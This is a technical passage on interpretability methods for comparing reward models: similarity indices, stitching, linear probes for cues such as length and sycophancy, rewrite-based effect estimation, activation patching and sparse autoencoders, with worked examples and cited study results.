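Comparing reward models requires subtracting each prompt's average activation before calculating a similarity index. Any language model computes very different activations for tax advice and for a poem, so without this step, an index calculated over many prompts mostly measures whether both models represent different prompts differently. The subtraction leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt, which margins depend on.

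### What the measures show across seeds

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow networks through training and found that lower layers reach their final form before higher ones. Later researchers disagree about what the paper implies for networks trained from different starting weights. Lu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such networks are strongly similar, while Kornblith and colleagues cite it as suggesting that their intermediate layers have little in common.

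Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check: if two networks differ only in their starting weights, layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than any other layer. They trained ten small image networks and counted how often each measure matched the right layers. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, while the best version of SVCCA was right 15.1% of the time, not far above chance for networks of about ten layers. This result made CKA the standard choice, but it comes from convolutional networks. On transformers, the design behind today's language models, every measure passed the check and the differences between measures were small.

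Ding and colleagues then found a serious weakness in CKA. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest, until each measure showed a larger change than the difference between two networks with different seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for positive or negative sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold at about 85%, when the probe was at 70%. A weighted form of CCA reached it at about 55%, with the probe at 75%, but was too sensitive to the choice of seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds were less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

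Ding and colleagues' next experiment is closer to the problem of reward models that agree on held-out pairs and diverge elsewhere. They used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. They compared each copy with the most accurate one to check whether larger differences in activations went with larger differences in accuracy on those pairs. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation was 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. The activations came from ordinary sentences, so the measures partly predicted reliance on a spurious cue without using the pairs designed to reveal it.

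That success did not extend to models that also differed in pretraining seed. Across 100 smaller BERTs, with ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 on a test involving antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on one involving numbers. Ding and colleagues note that this may be because accuracy varied less on these tests. Still, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds disagree more than those that differ only in fine-tuning seed, so the measures seem least informative for the models that disagree most.

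In the largest recent comparison across seeds, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (*Unraveling Syntax*, 2026) trained small transformers with 30 different seeds on an artificial language resembling Python and calculated linear CKA for all 435 pairs. For two-layer networks, the average was about 0.25 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and 0.54 in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. These figures are compatible with the near-perfect layer matching in the earlier study, because matching requires only that the corresponding layer score higher than the others. Networks that first trained for 20 rounds on a fragment of the language had more similar attention layers (0.30 against 0.25), even after 45 more rounds on the whole language.

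A CKA of 0.25 between two reward models is weak evidence that they work differently, since networks that differ only in seed can score that low. The score is more informative when compared with the CKA between reward models trained with the same base model, data and settings.

### How superposition and outliers distort the scores

Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives how this affects CKA. If two networks have the same n features, but each uses its own random directions to represent them in m neurons, their expected CKA is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, it is about 0.09, even though the networks represent the same features and lose no information if few are active at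 once.

Superposition can reverse a comparison between two pairs of networks. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, two networks that shared only some of their features could have a higher CKA than two that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features into fewer neurons. A developer comparing a pair of small reward models with a pair of large ones could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which pair shares more features.

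The formula assumes that the two packings are unrelated, which is a reasonable worst case for a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model. But two reward models with the same base inherit the same packing, so the assumption does not fit them and their CKA should drop much less.

One remedy is to compare features instead of neurons. When Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the simulated activations, most of the lost similarity came back. They found the same pattern in real image models, where one model's sparse features usually predicted the other's activations better than its raw neurons did. That test favours the features, because the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct both models' activations and gave the regression twice as many variables to work with. (Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models, build on a similar idea.)

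A few very large activations can also dominate CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. Their CKA was about 0.01 after training and 0.8 with random, untrained weights. Procrustes analysis also wrongly rated the untrained models as more similar. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations in the trained models, though the small set of word pairs may also have inflated the untrained CKA. A rank-based measure, the overlap between each text's nearest neighbours in the two models, was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (about 0.05). It makes sense to check for very large activations before calculating CKA, and to report a rank-based measure alongside it.

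The same study tested whether one model can use activations from another. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate middle-layer activations between models. For all three pairs of decoder models (the usual chatbot design), the translated activation was closest to the correct one of 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated activations into the receiving model as it generated text and checked whether the text resembled the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, it did in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with 0% when the activation came from a different question. The rate was also 0% for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the activations. Even the successful matches were loose. For example, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals.

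The one positive result is fragile, with only 30 trials per pair and a corrected p-value of 0.047. The failures may be due to Mistral's size, its compressed weights or a poor choice of layer. Even so, they show that activations can match well by one test and still have no detectable effect on the receiving model.

### Identical bodies, opposite rankings

CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance do not take the reward head into account, a more basic limitation that better data would not fix. Suppose again that P and Q have the same body but different heads, this time (1, 0) for P and (0.6, 0.8) for Q.

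| | Activation in both models | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Response B | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Margin, A minus B | (2, −2) | +2 | −0.4 |

P prefers A and Q prefers B, but their activations are the same, so CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0 on any set of responses.

The ten Gemma reward heads of Banerjee and colleagues are a real example of this situation. They describe the ten reward models as independently trained, but according to their appendix, the models share a frozen body. The team first trained one reward model from Gemma-2B-IT on about 50,000 preference pairs, stopping when the loss reached 0.3. They then attached nine more heads, froze the body, and trained the ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, for another half pass through the data. Because the body is shared, CKA between any two of the models is 1, and any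 disagreement comes from the heads.

The heads gave different scores to the same response. In all four categories of RewardBench, the median variance across the ten scores was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2. The margins also varied, so the heads differ by more than a constant.

The heads could still differ only in scale. If one head's weights were exactly twice another's, their margins would differ on every pair but never have opposite signs. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often two heads ranked a pair in opposite order. The heads may also have kept much of their random starting weights. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 2,060 optimiser steps can move a weight by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the random weights such a head usually starts with. The experiment shows that heads on one body can give different margins, but fully trained heads might agree more closely.

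### Different bodies, identical scores

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose P and Q each have two neurons and both heads are (1, 0), so only the first neuron affects the score. The second neuron has much larger values and responds to something different in each model.

| | Activation in P | Activation in Q | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | (1, 10) | (1, 10) | 1 |
| Response 2 | (1, −10) | (1, −10) | 1 |
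| Response 3 | (−1, 10) | (−1, −10) | −1 |
| Response 4 | (−1, −10) | (−1, 10) | −1 |

The two models never disagree, but their CKA is only about 0.0001. Their first neurons match perfectly and all other pairs of neurons are uncorrelated, so YᵀX has a single nonzero entry, 4, and its squared norm is 16. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 4 and 400 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of about 400. CKA is 16 divided by the product of these two norms, 160,016.

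The other indices do little better. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.98 out of a possible 2. SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold gives 0, because the second neuron accounts for 99.01% of the variance and the method discards the first, which is the only one that affects the scores. Plain CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. Stitching, however, gives the right answer, since a map that passes the first neuron from P to Q's head reproduces Q's scores exactly.

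The training loss doesn't require the direction that a reward head uses to compute the score to have a large variance. Two reward models may therefore have a low CKA because of differences that hardly affect either score, or a high CKA even though they differ along a low-variance direction that does affect the scores.

### Separating the body from the head

Stitching takes a simple form at the last layer. If M and c are the matrix and constant of the affine map from P's final activation to Q's, the score of the hybrid is

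w_Q·(M h_P + c) = (Mᵀw_Q)·h_P + constant

The right-hand side is a new linear head on P's body. An analyst can therefore test whether two reward models differ in the body or in the head by freezing P's body, fitting a new head to reproduce Q's margins, and testing it on pairs from held-out prompts. The fitting set needs many more pairs than the head has weights, or the new head could reproduce almost any margins.

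If the new head reproduces Q's margins even on the pairs where P and Q conflict, P's body contains what Q uses, and the models differ in how they weight it. In the example with identical bodies, the fitted head is (0.6, 0.8). If the new head fails on those pairs, Q's body computes something that P's final layer does not represent linearly. Running the test in both directions is worthwhile because P's body may contain everything Q uses while Q's body lacks something P uses. Running it on two models that differ only in fine-tuning seed shows how good a fit to expect.

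When the difference lies in the body, similarity indices can help locate it. The analyst calculates CKA and Procrustes distance at each layer, for the pair in question and for pairs that differ only in fine-tuning seed, and looks for the first layer at which that pair is clearly less alike than the others. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on two different datasets had similar early layers and dissimilar later ones. Reward models that share a base but were trained on different preference data may well follow the same pattern. For models with different bases, similarity may be low from the first layer on, and stitching at several depths is more informative.

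Two reward models' activations may diverge at a different layer from their scores. A similarity index is affected by all changes in the activations, including those orthogonal to the reward head's weights, which don't change the head's score. To find where the scores diverge, the analyst also needs layer-by-layer reward curves, which are computed by applying the reward head to each layer's activations.

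## Testing for a suspected cue with linear probes

Nadaf computed the reward margins of Skywork and ArmoRM at each layer on about 695 RewardBench pairs, and recorded how far through the network each margin first reached half of its final value. In Skywork, the average depth was nearly the same for every category, at 90% of the way through for helpfulness and safety, 91% for correctness and 93% for verbosity. In ArmoRM, the average ranged from 64% for correctness to 78% for safety, and the depth varied much more between pairs.

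The two models' curves have similar shapes, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85, but Nadaf calculated the correlations from a single pair per category. Any two curves that start near zero and rise late will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A late rise also doesn't show that the network forms its preference late, because training fits w only to the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information along other directions. ArmoRM's curves are approximate because its head computes 19 scores and weights them differently for each prompt, while Nadaf used the average of the 19 weight vectors as w.

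Reward curves can suggest where two models diverge, but not which property of the text causes the divergence. The analyst tests a suspected cue, such as length or hedging, by fitting a linear probe for it in each model.

### Building the pairs

The test starts with pairs of responses that differ in the cue and, ideally, in nothing else. *One Bias After Another* gives examples for several cues. For length, a language model solved school maths problems and then rewrote its correct solutions to be longer, which raised the average from 171 words to 477. For hedging, one response is "The answer is X" and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For agreement, the prompt includes the user's guess, and one response repeats that guess while the other gives a different answer.

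Within each agreement pair, the answer changes as well as the agreement. If most of the users' guesses are right, a probe fitted to these pairs will partly track correctness. Including equal numbers of right and wrong guesses prevents this.

Fixed templates work only for cues that fit into a stock phrase. For other cues, a language model can rewrite existing responses. For sycophancy, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses one instruction to make a response more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, and another to remove such language.

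### Why RATE rewrites twice

Language models tend to tidy up text when they rewrite it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe a film review full of typos, beginning "It wsa great to see", that a reward model scored at −7.6. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the review so that it no longer started with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone naively comparing the two scores would conclude that the reward model penalizes initial vowels.

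They fix this by rewriting the rewrite. The second version began "It was great to see", which restored the initial vowel but not the typos. Like the first rewrite, it scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero, which is surely correct.

Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the cue, and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. RATE (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) then estimates the cue's effect on the score as follows:

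- if y has the cue: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the cue: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Neither line uses the original response's score. Averaging over many responses gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting are equally likely in both directions and the amount they add to the score doesn't depend on the cue.

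RATE was tested by adding typos to reviews that began with a vowel and scoring them with FsfairX, a public reward model. As the share of misspelt words grew, both the single rewrite and a plain comparison of averages showed a growing penalty for initial vowels, while RATE's double rewrite stayed near zero. For length, a real cue, comparing averages gave a much larger effect than RATE did across several public reward models. NCSOFT developed one of these models to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. According to RATE, length bias fell less than the averages suggest, and the new model may penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

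The assumption about side effects is less secure for length, because shortening a response can drop facts and lengthening it can add them. Suppose a response lists six adverse effects of a drug, the first rewrite keeps three, and the second pads those three out. RATE compares the two rewrites, which isolates the padding. If the original is short, the first rewrite may add facts, and the comparison may mix padding with substance. Long and short originals can therefore give different results, so it makes sense to report them separately, as Reber and colleagues allow. Someone should also read a sample of the rewrites, since no formula can show that they changed the intended cue.

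Two reward models should be compared on the same rewrites. Subtracting one model's single-rewrite effect from the other's would not cancel the effect of typos that the rewrite adds or removes, because one model may penalise typos more heavily.

### Fitting a probe in each model

The analyst runs both responses of every pair through each reward model and records the activation at the final token, just before the reward head. The simplest probe is the difference of means:

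d = (average activation with the cue) − (average activation without it)

p = d / ‖d‖

Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to scores, but their rewritten pairs also work for probes. If tidying shifts both averages by the same amount, the shift cancels in d. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector p.

Logistic regression is the main alternative to the difference of means. It finds the direction that best separates the two groups, which may reflect a small but consistent by-product of the cue. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the groups, even if it varies a lot from pair to pair. *One Bias After Another* uses the difference of means because it was the best method for detecting concepts on the AxBench benchmark. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits logistic probes throughout a language model and uses their directions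 to steer its output.

A probe's accuracy on the pairs used to fit it means very little, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally separate the 1,000 activations from 500 pairs perfectly, even if their labels are random. Accuracy has to be measured on other prompts, with both responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes language models for the direction of cause and effect, follows this rule and also fits a control probe to shuffled labels.

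The test prompts should also cover other topics. A length probe fitted only to maths solutions might respond to the number of algebraic steps, which would be no use for letters or recipes. *One Bias After Another* found that its maths-based length probe still worked on general prompts in an older reward model with a strong length bias, but the team fitted a new probe to chat responses for a later test on open-ended chat.

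### Is the cue encoded?

A cue is encoded if a probe can recover it from the activations. But a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, so high accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which is possible only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two figures, which they call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

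For reward models, the more pressing worry is that a probe trained to detect one cue actually detects another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model solve a task when inserted into the model. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

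The same design can separate formatting from length. The analyst groups responses of similar length, shuffles the formatting labels within each group, and fits a control probe. If the real probe does no better than the control, it may only be detecting length.

A cue can be easy to decode but have little influence on the score. *One Bias After Another* reports AUCs of 0.996 to 1.000 for decoding length in four recent reward models, and 0.837 in the older DeBERTa model. Yet DeBERTa's scores follow length most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.61 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. These correlations don't control for quality, but they provide no evidence that models with a clearer length signal rely on it more.

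The AUCs for sycophancy were much lower, from 0.49 to 0.77. The probes in that test had to distinguish agreeing with a wrong guess from agreeing with a right one, which is harder than detecting agreement, so the low AUCs don't show that reward models fail to encode agreement.

### Does the reward head read it?

Moving an activation along a cue's direction p changes the head's output if w·p is not zero. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between w and p, (w·p)/‖w‖, which Nadaf calls alignment. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Probes fitted to shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline, because activations do not vary equally in all directions.

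Nadaf measured alignment for six concepts, along with a slope that shows how much the score changes when a multiple of the concept's direction is added to the activation:

| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
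| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Verbosity is the only concept whose alignment differs in sign between the models. ArmoRM's alignments are several times smaller, but they are cosines with the average of its 19 weight vectors, which is not the direction that produces its score on any particular prompt.

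It is odd that confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, both align positively with the reward in both models. The algebra suggests a reason. For a difference-of-means probe at the last layer,

w·d = (average score with the cue) − (average score without it)

so the cosine is positive exactly when the examples with the cue score higher on average. (This is exact only if the analyst takes activations after the network's final normalisation step.) The cosine therefore adds no independent evidence to the scores of the pairs used for fitting, and it inherits any flaw in those pairs. All six sets of positive examples may have had something else in common that Skywork favours, such as being fuller answers. The cosines between the six directions would help to check this.

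Because Skywork penalised flattery in separate tests, Nadaf suggests a different reading of the agreement result, in which Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattering agreement. That may be right, but the same positive alignment would appear if the positive examples shared some other property.

### Does changing it change the score?

A dose-response test adds αp to the activation for several values of α and records the score each time. Nadaf used values from −2 to 2 and found that Skywork's score changed almost perfectly linearly with α. Nadaf took this as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts as linear directions.

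The straight lines are much weaker evidence than they seem. Nadaf's library works at the last layer by default, and there

w·(h + αp) + b = original score + α(w·p)

This is a straight line for any direction, including a random one, apart from small effects of normalisation. The slopes fit this explanation, because Skywork's slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times its alignment for all six concepts, which makes the slopes the same measurement as the alignments in different units.

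To learn more, the analyst has to add the direction at an earlier layer, where the remaining layers may amplify it, counteract it or leave it unused. The size of the added vector should be a multiple of ‖d‖, the natural difference between responses with and without the cue, because a much larger vector creates activations that no real text would produce. *Causal Tongue-Tie* intervenes more gently by swapping the positions of the two members of a pair along the direction.

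A probe can detect information that a model barely uses, so testing a suspected cue also requires removing it and measuring the effect. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) fitted probes to BERT's final layer, removed the directions they found, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't change.

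A probe's direction can affect a model's output even if it includes components that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, with larger sets of features, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes in Qwen3 14B could often recover a word's category, but their directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

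### The cue's contribution to a margin

An analyst comparing two reward models wants to know how much the cue contributes to each model's margin on a particular pair. Let Δh = h_A − h_B. Any vector splits into a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

Δh = (p·Δh)p + rest

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

margin = (w·p)(p·Δh) + w·rest

The first term, the cue's contribution, is the head's weight on the direction, w·p, multiplied by the difference between the two responses along that direction, p·Δh. The contribution is zero if either factor is zero.

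In the two-number example from the first section, Δh was (1, −3), with correctness first and length second, and the weights were (2, 0.5) for model P and (2, 1) for model Q. With a perfect length probe, p = (0, 1), the contributions are

- P: 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, out of a margin of +0.5
- Q: 1 × (−3) = −3, out of a margin of −1

The rest of the margin is +2 in both models, so length accounts for the whole disagreement. In real models, the analyst would put the contributions on the same standardised scale as the margins.

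Badly built pairs distort this result. Suppose the longer responses in the fitting pairs were also more correct, by three units for every four units of length. The probe would then be (0.6, 0.8), and the contributions would be −2.88 for P and −3.6 for Q. These differ by 0.72 instead of 1.5, so length would appear to explain only about half of the disagreement.

The cosine between P's probe and Q's probe doesn't show how much either head relies on the cue, even when the two models share a base and the cosine is meaningful. If the base models differ, the cosine is meaningless because each model has its own arbitrary axes, and two perfect length probes could be at right angles. If the activations also differ in size, such as 4,096 entries in Skywork and 2,048 in a reward model built on Gemma-2B, the cosine is undefined. Rotating one model's activations changes the cosine but leaves both factors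 of the contribution the same, because w, p and Δh rotate together.

The contribution changes if a model's activations are stretched along some directions, because stretching alters which vectors are at right angles. The product w·d does not change under any invertible linear change, because it is the average margin on the pairs used for fitting. If the two models' contributions differ in a way that their average margins on these pairs do not, there is reason to doubt the probe.

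### Opposite signs in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf also scored a few handmade pairs with and without each cue. The effect sizes below are the average score difference divided by its standard deviation, and are positive when the model favours the response with the cue:

| Cue | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confident tone | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Markdown formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
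| Flattering agreement | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

Skywork penalised confidence and formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. This difference could explain many of their disagreements if it held up, but a t-test on two pairs with these effect sizes gives a p-value of at least about 0.2 for confidence and 0.4 for formatting. The very large effect sizes for flattery come from dividing by the spread of just two numbers. A test of repetition used a single pair and produced an infinite effect size. Nadaf calls the results directional and recommends at least 30 pairs per cue.

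*One Bias After Another* gives some reason to doubt the result for confidence. It tested a later Skywork model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, on four large sets of questions. Given two copies of a wrong answer, one of them hedged, the model scored the unhedged copy higher at least 90% of the time on every set. The two studies used different models and wording, so this doesn't refute Nadaf's finding, but it suggests that two pairs are too few to determine even the sign of the effect.

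### Attribution and activation patching

A score can also be split by component instead of by cue. Each of the 32 layers in these models has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds a vector to the running activation. A part's linear attribution is the dot product of w with that vector. By this measure, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the margin for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category for both models.

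Activation patching tests what a component does by changing its output. Nadaf ran each model on the preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response, let the later layers recompute, and measured the change in score. The components with large attributions did not have large patching effects, which they would have had if attribution revealed causes. The rank correlation between attribution and patching effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP had the largest attribution (5.60), but the first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect (30.31).

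Each average comes from only three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The individual correlations range from −0.445 to −0.067 for Skywork and from −0.282 to +0.125 for ArmoRM. Patching all 64 components is practical for only a limited number of pairs because it took about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution.

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths can compensate for a change in a late layer but not for damage to an early one. The patching method may also be partly responsible. When two responses differ in length, the library copies activations only up to the end of the shorter one. If the rejected response is shorter, the final token of the preferred one keeps its original activation. The last layer affects the score only through that token, so patching that layer would have no effect, however important it is. Patching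 the first layer replaces much of the text's initial representation. The resulting effect of 30.31 is nearly five times Skywork's average helpfulness margin of 6.4, which looks more like disruption than the transfer of a preference.

Attribution still can't establish a cause, but the negative correlation needs a repeat on pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

Patching between two models on the same text avoids the length problem. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, replaced the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, one layer at a time, with those of its instruction-tuned version. On 80 preference pairs, patching the middle layers did the most to make the model favour the preferred response. One control inserted random activations, and another inserted the model's own, which should change nothing. The study covers a single pair of small language models, but its design would suit two reward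 models with the same base. On pairs that P and Q rank in opposite order, the analyst would insert P's activations into Q, one layer at a time, and note where Q's margin changes sign. Repeating this with only the component along the cue's probe would test whether that direction is enough to reverse Q's ranking.

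## Searching for unnamed features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can only test a cue that someone already suspects, and some of the cues behind people's choices are hard to guess. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that responses that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often in Community Alignment, a public preference dataset, even after controlling for length. Sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, which is a more likely explanation than dislike of environmentalism, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant, but few people would think to fit a probe for it.

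With a sparse autoencoder, the analyst finds the features first and names them afterwards.

### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has more features than the activation has entries, to allow for superposition. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety in reward models, used 16,384 features, eight times the number of entries, and allowed at most 64 to be active at once.

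Each feature i has a decoder vector dᵢ, which is a direction in activation space. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active in an activation h:

f = TopK(E(h − c))

Here E is a matrix with one row per feature, and c is a constant vector. TopK is the sparsity rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

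ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts E, c and the decoder vectors to minimise the loss ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many texts. Without the sparsity rule, a dictionary this large could reproduce an activation in countless ways. The rule allows only k features per activation, so the loss is lower if each feature stands for something that recurs across texts. The loss does not require this to be something a person would recognise.

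An older design uses a penalty instead of TopK. It sets negative values to zero and adds λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) to the loss, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used this design on language models after RLHF. They trained two dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations and asked GPT-4 to describe only the features that matched most closely across the two, because a feature found in both is less likely to be an artefact.

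### Splitting the score among features

At the last layer the score is w·h + b, so a sum of features gives a sum of contributions to the score:

r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·(h − ĥ) + constant

The weight of feature i in the score is w·dᵢ, which is the same for every text and can be calculated without running the model. The term w·(h − ĥ) is the part of the score that the dictionary does not reproduce. When two responses' scores are subtracted, the constant cancels, and each feature contributes its difference in activation times its weight. Nadaf includes this calculation in the reward-lens library but lists running it on a reward model as a future experiment.

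Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0) for correctness, (0, 1) for thanking the user and (−0.6, −0.8) for including a link. Response A is more correct and includes a link, while response B thanks the user. Models P and Q have the same body, but P's head is (2, 1) and Q's is (2, 0).

| | Active in A | Active in B | Weight in P | Share of P's margin | Weight in Q | Share of Q's margin |
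|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 1 | 2 | +2 | 2 | +2 |
| Thanks | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Link | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | +0.2 | | +0.2 |
| Margin, A minus B | | | | −0.8 | | +1.0 |

The decoder rebuilds A as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (1.4, −0.8). A's true activation is (1.5, −0.8), and the missing 0.1 adds 0.2 to both margins. B's reconstruction is exact.

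P prefers B and Q prefers A. Their margins differ by 1.8, of which the thanks feature accounts for 1 and the link feature for 0.8. No feature contributes more to either margin than correctness, but correctness explains none of the disagreement. An analyst comparing two reward models should therefore rank features by the difference between their contributions in the two models. If the models' bodies differ, each model needs its own dictionary, and the analyst has to match features between the dictionaries before comparing their contributions.

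### From a layer to a tested explanation

The first decision is which layer to use. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the activation just before the reward head, where the split above is exact. Other researchers chose earlier layers, often halfway or three quarters of the way through the network, where features may be easier to interpret. But the later layers can then amplify or cancel a feature, so w·dᵢ no longer gives its effect on the score.

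The analyst then trains a dictionary or reuses one. Nadaf estimates that training takes 8 to 24 hours per layer on one A100 processor. Public dictionaries exist for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, and *SteerRM* (2026) reuses pretrained dictionaries to suppress formatting features in existing reward models. Fine-tuning changes the activations, though, so a reused dictionary may reconstruct them less well. It may also lack features specific to the preference data. Shi and colleagues trained their dictionary first on general text and then on their safety data. To test it, they used the features to find the 0.5% of training pairs most related to safety, flipped those pairs' labels, and trained a new reward model. Safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1% when the dictionary had been trained in both stages, but only to 91.1% when it had been trained only on general text.

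Beigi and colleagues also added a multiple of (w·h − w·ĥ)² to the loss to penalise errors along w. The usual loss weights errors in all directions equally, so a dictionary can miss a low-variance direction that determines the score.

The analyst then ranks the features by their contributions. At the last layer, the contributions are available directly. At earlier layers, the analyst has to ablate each feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and letting the remaining layers recompute the score. Doing this for 32,000 features on thousands of texts takes a lot of compute. It is faster to estimate all the effects from gradients and ablate only the few hundred features with the largest estimates.

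A feature that contributes a lot to scores everywhere may not explain the cases of interest. Beigi and colleagues had a small set of responses with undeservedly high scores. For each feature, they took its average contribution on those responses, subtracted its average contribution on ordinary text, and divided by its standard deviation on ordinary text. They flagged features that raised the score and were more than two standard deviations above normal. The same calculation would work with cases where two reward models confidently disagree. Their results come from a substitute reward model, which they inferred by comparing a language model's responses before and after RLHF.

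A person or a language model then reads the texts that most activate a highly ranked feature and proposes a label. To test the label, the analyst adds the supposed cue to new responses, or removes it, and checks whether the feature's activation and the score both change as predicted. Ablating the feature at the same time shows how much of the score change depends on it. At the last layer, ablation changes the score by exactly the calculated contribution, so only the edited text provides new evidence.

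### Thanks, apologies and links in an early reward model

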